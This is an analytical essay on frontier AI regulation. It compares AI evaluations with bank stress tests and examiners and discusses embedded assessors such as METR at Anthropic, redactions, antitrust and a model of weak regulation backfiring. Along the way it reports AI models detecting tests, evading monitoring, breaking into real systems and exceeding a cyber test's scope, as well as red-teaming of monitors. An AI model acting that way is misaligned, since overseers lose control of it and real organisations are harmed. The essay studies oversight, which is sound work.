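Investors also learned something new from the published results. According to Niepmann and Stebunovs, Flannery and colleagues found unusually large share price movements and more trading after American results came out, and Petrella and Resti found that investors also learned from the 2011 European test. But regulators' figures can be biased too. Niepmann and Stebunovs also cite Bird and colleagues, who concluded that the Federal Reserve had skewed its projections to make large banks look stronger and poorly capitalised ones look weaker.

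There is less evidence on whether banks became better at studying risk. The Federal Reserve says that company-run tests improve banks' methods, but the passage of its proposal that makes this claim includes no measurements. In the European data, models improved more at banks with less spare capital, perhaps because supervisors examined those banks more closely. The German banks that adopted internal models had to build extensive risk systems, which probably required research that some of them would not otherwise have done. So the rules may have led banks to do more research on risk but also biased the results.

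### Published and secret AI tests

California lets AI developers pick their own tests, which is closer to the European treatment of bank models than to the American one. The developers have more freedom than German banks had, because no supervisor has to approve their tests. But they may have less incentive to underestimate risk, because a worse result costs them money mainly through what their own frameworks require them to do.

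Academics can improve a published test or show that it measures the wrong thing. But a company can also train its model on cases like those in the test, which produces the misleading results that Kutasov and colleagues found. Niepmann and Stebunovs found much the same pattern in banking, where models fitted each year's stress-test scenario without predicting losses much better.

A secret test is harder to train for, but a developer that fails one can't easily show that the test was wrong, and outsiders can't check whether a developer that passes deserved to. The banks' lawsuit shows that companies may object strongly when a secret result costs them money. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. Banks learned to anticipate the Federal Reserve's results while its models were still partly secret, and an AI company that submits many versions of a model could learn about a hidden test from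 the scores.

AI regulators could publish the dangers they are testing for and the scoring method but keep the individual cases secret and replace them regularly. They could also require a company to hand over a fixed copy of its model before they reveal the cases, much as the Federal Reserve now plans to measure banks' assets before publishing its draft scenario. Another of its changes is to give banks with large trading operations two market shocks each year and count the larger loss, so a bank that prepares for only one shock gains little.

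According to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*, Barr favours making the tests non-binding while raising every bank's minimum capital. Banks would then have less to lose from an honest result, and so less incentive to game the test. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the think tank Better Markets, also wants to stop using the test to set capital, as 鲍 reports. He would use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. An AI regulator could similarly require strong safeguards whatever the score and use tests to learn where those safeguards fail. But a company might put less effort into a test with no consequences.

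### Loans default often, and AI catastrophes don't

Loan defaults are common enough that Behn and colleagues could show the German estimates were wrong. Their data for 2008 covered 66,045 lending relationships, and at default rates of 2% to 3%, well over a thousand of those loans would default within a year. With that many defaults, a gap between 1.8% and 2.5% is easy to detect.

AI researchers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Suppose a company estimates that its models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year, when the true chance is 1 in 100. The probability of going ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% at the estimated rate and 90% at the true rate, so ten such years would barely help a regulator tell which rate was correct. A company could therefore underestimate the risk far more than the German banks did without anyone being able to prove it.

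Stress tests have a milder version of the same problem, because severe recessions are rare and each is different. But economists can study past recessions and check the models against ordinary losses in between. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to compare a company's predicted rate of smaller failures, such as a model evading its monitoring, with the actual rate in real use. Companies have enough transcripts to try this. It would show whether their estimates of common failures are honest and accurate, but a catastrophe might have quite different causes.

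Loans also can't detect that they are part of a stress test, as some AI models can.

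## What changes when outside examiners work inside the company?

Stress tests happen once a year, but the largest American banks also have government examiners working with them year-round. On October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, would get employee-like access to the company, and compared them to resident bank examiners. A month later, OpenAI announced its own pilots with four outside groups. Outside evaluators with this kind of continuing access are called embedded assessors. They can't compel a company to do anything, but METR's work at Anthropic has already corrected parts of the company's public account.

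Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using the model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model alone would not reveal a gap in them. Apollo adds that the problem behind the Hugging Face hack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo had something to gain, since it was preparing to become an embedded assessor when it wrote this, but its argument seems right.

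### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR's six staff publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower publishing rights.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the company's pilot with four outside groups as much more restrictive. One of those groups, Transluce, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

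| Assessor | What it studies | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk across the company, with employee-like access | Its own reports, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Its own findings; OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
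| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings, to help monitor and debug training | Lessons from the work as it goes on |

One of OpenAI's more important restrictions bars Apollo from publishing anything it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer mentioned that a team had dropped a planned safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo would need to find a record of the decision or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and considers them an essential part of the deal. OpenAI also can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply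 because it is unfavourable.

The restriction on Transluce is more serious. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. Outsiders know least about these internal models, and Apollo worries about them most. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will read them. It will also tell the public which requests for more access OpenAI refused.

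OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay makes sense for a security weakness that an attacker could use, but less so for a finding that a company's tests are poor, because publishing that doesn't help an attacker much and the fix could take a year.

The teams are small. METR's work at Anthropic from August to October took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which would be nearly four times as much work if they are all full-time.

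### Money and independence

METR took no payment from Anthropic for that work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Transluce and its staff are taking no money from OpenAI either, although OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and desks. METR can afford to work unpaid because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026 (METR, *Updates*).

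Even an assessor that doesn't need a company's money needs its permission to work inside it. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part, officially to check for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and decides whether to grant more access. Transluce hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. The assessors would know, without being told, that a harsh report in January might make that negotiation harder.

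Goodfire's position is the most awkward. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But its work with OpenAI could be very useful for alignment research without being much of a check on the company.

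### METR's review of misalignment risk

Anthropic publishes risk reports that judge how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In the second, published in August 2026, it raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

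*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the first rating on October 20. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

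METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the fact that it agreed. A company whose alignment research has made its models safe can expect some of that safety to carry over to the next model. But if the models are safe because they are weak, the case for their safety weakens as they become more capable, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving fast.

METR's review did not test the new arrangement. METR agreed to do it before the October announcement, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and accepted terms under which Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's check.

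### METR's assessment of research speed

Two documents from the eleven weeks inside Anthropic came out on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the company was improving its models. The evaluators interviewed about fifteen staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

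METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

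METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks.

The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. The August report had placed those models below Anthropic's early warning threshold, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed it.

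The dispute was over how the public report described a number close to 2. The report said AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded a factor of 2. METR's figure of 1.97, mentioned earlier, came from one of the private indicators, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

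The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty, which readers needed to judge whether the company was near its threshold. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the omission, because the public statement contained no obvious error. For regulators, this may be the best argument so far for embedded assessors.

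### What Anthropic redacted

For the November work, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the "narrow" redactions in its October announcement. The work began two months before that announcement, so later reports should show whether the narrower right makes a difference. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that this evidence was removed, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

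Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, and the pattern of redactions supports this. The company let METR publish an unredacted review in which METR called Anthropic's evidence on misalignment inadequate, but it heavily redacted material on how fast its research was going and why, which is what a competitor would most like to know. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk of misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is also consistent with this explanation. METR said there that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

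The redactions look more like commercial secrecy, as with Google DeepMind's publication limits, than an attempt to hide bad news. The effect on other researchers is similar, though. They can read METR's conclusion, but they can't check it or use the evidence in their own work on measuring automated research.

### Did outside review change any research?

In the clearest case, a company found an incident while preparing material for outside assessors, before the assessors had found anything themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts to share with METR in August noticed a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

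Anthropic then widened its search to the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier, about 3,400 times as many. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million (roughly 2%), which Claude then reviewed. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. METR's involvement led, by accident, to a much larger investigation. Preparing documents for an outsider forces somebody to check that they are complete, which might be useful even when the outsider is mediocre.

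The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. This prompted Anthropic to investigate what the incident revealed about the model's alignment. It published the results in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as an independent report. The institute has also stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests.

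METR has also influenced how Anthropic argues for its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February case that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and recommended better surveys and more use of measures that would give earlier warning.

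The August report did contain such measures, including the one from which METR calculated 1.97. Anthropic may have added them on METR's advice, because its older tests had stopped being informative, or both. METR wrote that the threshold had plausibly been crossed, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though its securities filings had been moving toward that conclusion since October.

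METR has tested the companies' defences too. One of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and a METR employee and one from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses in both exercises. A company gets free expert research this way, and it can fix what the testers find.

The changes in these cases were to searches, surveys, reports and monitoring. That is alignment research, but it is the measurable kind that laws already encourage. None of these cases shows a company starting a long research programme because an assessor asked for one.

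### Were the companies expecting a law?

Mowshowitz points out, in OpenAI's favour, that no law required any of this. METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and had earlier run pilot assessments with several developers. Some of this cooperation would exist without the new laws.

Companies promised much deeper access in September 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) traces these promises to a call by the heads of the leading companies to slow frontier AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. By then Illinois had passed its audit law, OpenAI had asked California for stricter rules, and the Hugging Face hack had put AI agents in the news. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on the hack to the US Senate on September 30. A company that expected inspectors anyway had good reason to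 invite ones it already knew and help write the terms.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says the November pilots fulfil commitments it made under the White House Accord. He noticed that it didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. The agreement with the government apparently gave OpenAI something definite to comply with. It is harder to say whether the agreement also led OpenAI to do less than Altman had promised, since pilots often start small.

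If companies give outside examiners access mainly because they fear legislation, that access should shrink when the fear passes. Transluce and Apollo have both said they will publish the conditions they worked under, so the next year or two may test this.

### What bank examiners can and can't do

Outside AI assessors such as METR have less power than bank examiners but more freedom to publish what they find. A bank examiner works for the government, can demand nearly any record, and can require the bank to fix a problem. METR has neither power. An examiner's findings, however, are "confidential supervisory information", a legal category that covers examination reports, ratings and most of what passes between a bank and its supervisor. The information belongs to the regulator, and even the bank may not publish it without permission. METR can say publicly that Anthropic's evidence is inadequate,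 while a bank examiner with the same opinion of a bank would have to tell the bank privately.

Keeping examination results secret is better justified in banking than in AI, because news of a bad examination could start a run and destroy a bank that might have recovered. Customers have no similar reason to rush to stop using an AI model.

Placing examiners inside banks has not guaranteed that regulators act. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. Its examiners had more access to banks than AI assessors have to AI companies, but Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which staff hesitated to disagree with their superiors, waited for consensus, and sometimes deferred too much to the banks they supervised.

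The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank, led by Michael Barr, found that supervisors had underestimated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. They had identified some of its weaknesses but had not done enough to make it fix them in time. The review blamed this partly on a policy change that made supervisors less assertive and led them to gather more evidence before acting.

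Something similar could happen with AI, and perhaps sooner, because the assessors have no power to enforce their conclusions. METR told Anthropic in May that its evidence on automated research was inadequate, and in October that its evidence on misalignment was too. Both times METR agreed that the risk was low, so little was at stake. It will be harder when METR thinks a model is dangerous and Anthropic wants to use it. Under the current arrangement, METR could publish its opinion, but Anthropic could still use the model.

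### Government examiners or an industry body?

The weakest part of the current arrangements is that a company can refuse access or choose its examiners. A federal AI examiner, modelled on bank supervision, would fix this. The examiner could also read the forecasts and research data that Anthropic kept out of METR's report, since a government employee with a duty of secrecy wouldn't pass them to competitors. New York, which has its AI office inside the state's banking regulator, is closest to this model.

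However, the public might know less. If the government adopted banking's confidentiality rules along with its system of examiners, a finding like METR's about the factor of 2 would stay confidential, and other alignment researchers would lose a source of information they have only just gained. A law could avoid this by letting examiners publish their conclusions and keep only the evidence secret, roughly as METR did in November.

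Staffing would be difficult too. The experts who drafted the European Code wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, and governments would be hiring from the same small field as the companies.

An industry-funded self-regulator might find hiring easier. The usual model is FINRA, which American stockbrokers pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. It can write rules and fine its members, and it doesn't depend on Congress for its budget. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can offend one without much risk to its income. If five AI developers shared the cost of a similar body equally, each would provide a fifth of its income, and two of them acting together could seriously damage it. Compulsory membership and fees set by the government would help, but would make it close to an ordinary regulator.

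Under any of these designs, examiners may come to see things as the company does. They work beside its staff, hear its reasons every day, and may want a job there later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, so OpenAI has at least recognised the problem. In AI safety, many assessors and company researchers already belonged to the same small community, so assessors may share the company's assumptions from their first day, including its view of which risks are worth studying.

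METR's reports from 2026 don't seem lenient toward Anthropic, but METR had been inside the company for less than three months, while the examiners Beim described had been in place for years. A regulator could rotate assessors between companies, or ask a second group to repeat part of an assessment without seeing the first group's conclusions. Working at both Anthropic and OpenAI helps METR compare them, but anything it tends to miss could affect what the public learns about two of the leading developers.

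## What happens to safety research outside the covered companies?

Few outside researchers get to work inside an AI company, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. Universities, nonprofits and smaller developers mostly depend on what the largest companies publish, so rules for those companies can help or harm research everywhere else. There is almost no direct evidence on which happens, but one economic model predicts that rules for the developers of general-purpose AI won't make products less safe, while weak rules for the businesses that adapt it can.

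### Published methods and hired researchers

If a law leads a covered company to invent a better test for deception and publish it, a start-up can use the test for free. The start-up can also copy useful parts of the company's safety framework. But SB 53 requires only summaries of a company's risk assessments, which may not be enough for another laboratory to repeat an experiment. The EU Code requires much more detail, but companies send that detail to the AI Office.

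Covered companies may also hire university researchers to meet their new duties. Suppose a researcher makes three useful findings a year at a university and publishes them all. At a company, with more computing power, the same person makes six and publishes two. The company's models may be safer as a result, but everyone else learns of one fewer finding each year. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have tracked whether researchers moved to the covered companies after SB 53. The loss could matter, because universities published more safety papers than five large companies did in a count by Strauss and colleagues that ran to early 2025.

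### Developers below the thresholds

The state laws cover a company above both thresholds whether or not it releases open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A smaller developer can release a capable open-weight model without publishing a framework. The developer can't recall the model later, and users can train away the safeguards.

Foreign competitors complicate this further. A few weeks after the June export-control order took Claude Fable 5 offline, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and then published the weights, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*. The episode doesn't test the frontier AI laws, since the order didn't rely on them, but it shows how quickly customers can find a model from a company under different rules.

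Open-weight models are also valuable for alignment research because academics can study their internal workings, which they can't do with a closed model even as paying customers. Extending every duty to small open-weight developers might therefore discourage some of the releases that outside researchers need.

The laws barely affect universities directly. A big university can easily take in more than $500 million a year, but it is very unlikely to train a model with 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* notes that an earlier version of New York's law exempted universities' academic research, while California's law has no broad exemption.

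### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that build a product in turn. A general-purpose developer first chooses how much to invest in its model's safety and how much in its performance. A downstream company, which might for example adapt the model to summarise doctors' notes, then decides how much of each to add. The companies share the revenue from the finished product, and both earn nothing if either withdraws. Before either invests, a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the finished product, or both.

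In the basic example, each unit of safety or performance brings in revenue of 1, the two companies split the revenue equally, and adding *x* units costs *x*². A company that adds *x* units of safety therefore gains 0.5*x* − *x*², which is highest when *x* is 0.25. Each company adds 0.25, so without regulation the product's safety is 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to have safety of at least 0.4, which is below the 0.5 it already had. The developer knows that the downstream company must reach 0.4 however little the developer invests. If the developer still invests 0.25, it earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25², or about 0.19, from safety. If it invests nothing, the downstream company has to add the whole 0.4, and the developer earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The developer therefore invests nothing, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

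Without the rule, this trick would have failed. The downstream company would have added its usual 0.25 and stopped, leaving the developer with only 0.125.

The table shows the results of the same equations with no rule and under three possible rules. It leaves out performance, which doesn't change in this example.

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Downstream company adds | Product's safety | Developer's profit from safety | Downstream company's profit from safety |
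|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the finished product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.35 for the developer's model | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.35 for the developer's model and 0.70 for the finished product | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A rule that applies only to the downstream company makes the product less safe here if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before. Above 0.5, the rule makes the product safer than it was, but the developer still contributes nothing to safety until the minimum reaches 0.75. Above 0.75, the downstream company would pull out unless the developer invested more.

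Both companies do better under the last rule than under no rule. Each pays the full cost of its safety work but keeps only half the revenue from it, so each does too little. Both would gain if both did more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. A rule that binds both solves this problem.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in any version of the model with this general type of cost, some weak rule for the downstream company will backfire, as long as both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. This happens even if the companies can renegotiate how they split the revenue. A rule that applies only to the developer never backfires.

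### Rules for general-purpose developers

The frontier AI laws mainly bind the general-purpose developer, so the model's predictions about them are fairly encouraging. It predicts that a demanding rule makes the product safer and that the downstream company benefits from the developer's extra work. It also predicts that a rule has no effect if it requires less than the developer already does. This may be true of much of SB 53, since the largest developers had already written safety frameworks.

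The model gives more reason to worry about proposals to regulate how businesses use AI instead of how developers build it. A developer might do less alignment research if it expected those businesses to meet the safety standard. The businesses couldn't easily replace that work, because they can't find or fix deception that an AI system learned in training.

This is a theoretical model, and Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that it doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. It treats safety as a single number that the regulator can observe, but an AI company can improve a test score without making its AI system much safer. The frontier laws mostly require plans, tests and reports, and set no minimum level of safety. The theoretical model also has only one general-purpose developer, so it can't predict what happens when several compete.

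The model also assumes that the downstream company can add safety but can't remove it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that further training can weaken a real AI model's safeguards, especially when its weights are public. A strict rule for the original developer would then protect the public less than the third row of the table indicates.

### Does antitrust law stop companies sharing safety work?

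AI companies could avoid repeating one another's research by sharing it, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from collaborating, even if their fears are unfounded. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation are legal.

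The legal risk depends on what the companies want to do together. They could test each other's models, exchange alignment methods, report near misses to one another or pool computing power for safety work. They could also agree to pause development if a model crossed a danger threshold. Such an agreement is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. Even exchanging research can create legal risk if it reveals commercially sensitive information, such as when a company plans to release its next model.

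Companies have cooperated despite uncertainty about antitrust law. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Antitrust law may still have prevented some joint work, but nobody appears to have counted the projects that companies dropped on legal advice.

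Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and asking the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. Within days, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow development, which could harm paying subscribers (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026)). Even if the case fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about joint research.

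The companies want legal protection. Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July that would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. The companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports.

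For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The most common answer was that companies don't need an antitrust exemption but would benefit from guidance. The Justice Department can already review a planned agreement and say in a letter whether it would object, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue advisory opinions. One expert noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

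Another expert doubted that the agencies could legally excuse an agreement that harms competition on the grounds that it makes AI safer. On that view, a joint test that helps every company improve its product should be much easier to defend than an agreement to delay releases. Most alignment research resembles the joint test, so the argument over a slowdown may make sharing research seem riskier than it is. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

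Clear guidance would probably remove much of the remaining doubt. In 2024, the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They were working on new ones in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### The Frontier Model Forum

The large developers also cooperate through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead lists its members in 2025 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's AI Safety Fund gives some of the companies' money to independent researchers. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement for members to share safety information.

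A shared body doesn't make an illegal agreement legal, but it gives the companies a regular place to exchange safety information and limits what they need to discuss directly. Felstead thinks such a body works well for general principles and some information sharing, while direct partnerships allow closer technical work and binding commitments.

Very little is public about how the information-sharing agreement works. If a member discovers a new way to get round a model's safeguards and tells only the other members, six large companies can fix their models while a small developer remains exposed. Some secrecy is sensible until the members have fixed the weakness. After that, withholding it mainly hurts developers and academics outside the Forum, and it would give the members a safety advantage that their smaller competitors couldn't get.

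### Do large companies want rules their rivals can't afford?

Critics suspect that the leading companies support regulation because it protects them from competition. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan for federal legislation "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry has so much influence over its regulation that the rules serve the industry instead of the public.

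The argument is simplest for fixed costs. Suppose complying with a law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 5% for one that takes in $100 million. The larger company might be willing to pay $5 million to burden its competitor.

The usual reply to the charge that large AI companies use regulation to hold back start-ups is that the thresholds are high. Under the state laws, a company with $100 million in revenue has none of the main duties. The relative cost is greatest for a company just over the $500 million line, which would pay 1% of its revenue, and a company that size is hardly a start-up. SB 53's history also doesn't fit the charge very well, since advocacy groups sponsored the bill and OpenAI at first opposed it.

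The thresholds only partly address the critics' concern, because a small company may expect to grow past them. In the banking simulation by Alvero and colleagues, the prospect of stricter rules later kept some small banks from entering the market. AI start-ups might be less discouraged, because a company whose revenue grows fast spends little time near the threshold.

The accusation is more convincing against the request for an antitrust exemption, because a broad exemption would let the leading companies agree to compete less, whereas a transparency law makes them do extra work. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", and the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing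 of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" but also propose a way to organise safety talks.

A company can benefit from a rule and still be right that the public needs it. For safety research, the company's motive matters less than how the rule affects what outsiders know. A requirement to publish test methods helps smaller developers even if a large company supported it for selfish reasons. A private agreement among the leading companies could leave smaller developers knowing less.

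### New York's research centre at Binghamton

New York is paying for safety research outside the companies it regulates. In January 2026 the state announced a research centre at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) describes the centre's purpose as foundational technical research into the safety, security and transparency of AI. The funding is a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP, and $25 million from SUNY for research facilities and equipment.

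Governor Kathy Hochul formally launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research on November 10, the day the state opened its register of large frontier developers. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state's new AI office review companies' safety frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It will also train AI safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). If it succeeds, universities and regulators will have more experts to hire and will lose less when a company recruits one of theirs.

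Limited computing power is another obstacle for academics. The centre will use Empire AI, a computing facility in Buffalo that New York's leading universities share. When Hochul first proposed Empire AI, she warned that researchers and public interest groups were "being left behind", and that this had serious consequences for AI safety (Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence*). California's SB 53 also provides for a public computing cloud, CalCompute.

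The centre's budget is modest, though. It will bring together more than 80 researchers, according to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*. The $30 million gift comes to about $375,000 per researcher, so it can't pay all their salaries for long, but many of them presumably already have university jobs. The whole $55 million is also less than the roughly $71 million METR raised in six months.

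Lack of access to models may limit outside researchers more than lack of money. Academics can test a released model, but the RAISE Act doesn't require companies to let a university examine the models they use only internally. In its January announcement, SUNY promised independent research and shared computing power but didn't mention access to unreleased models. The state's AI office could share more with the centre when the two review frameworks together, but the researchers might then have to keep some of what they learn confidential.

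## Which rule designs encourage companies to investigate and publish?

A duty to report works better if the law also penalizes companies for failing to look for problems or makes it less risky to admit them. Regulators in aviation, pollution control and medicine have tried several ways of doing this. Some of the most careful evidence comes from American factories that reported their own violations and then had fewer toxic accidents, but only factories with clean records improved. The frontier AI laws already use parts of these approaches, though nobody has yet measured their effect on AI companies.

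### A duty to test

The most direct remedy is to require companies to test their products, so that they can't benefit from not knowing about a flaw. Drug companies have a strong duty of this kind, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug only after seeing trial evidence that it is safe and effective.

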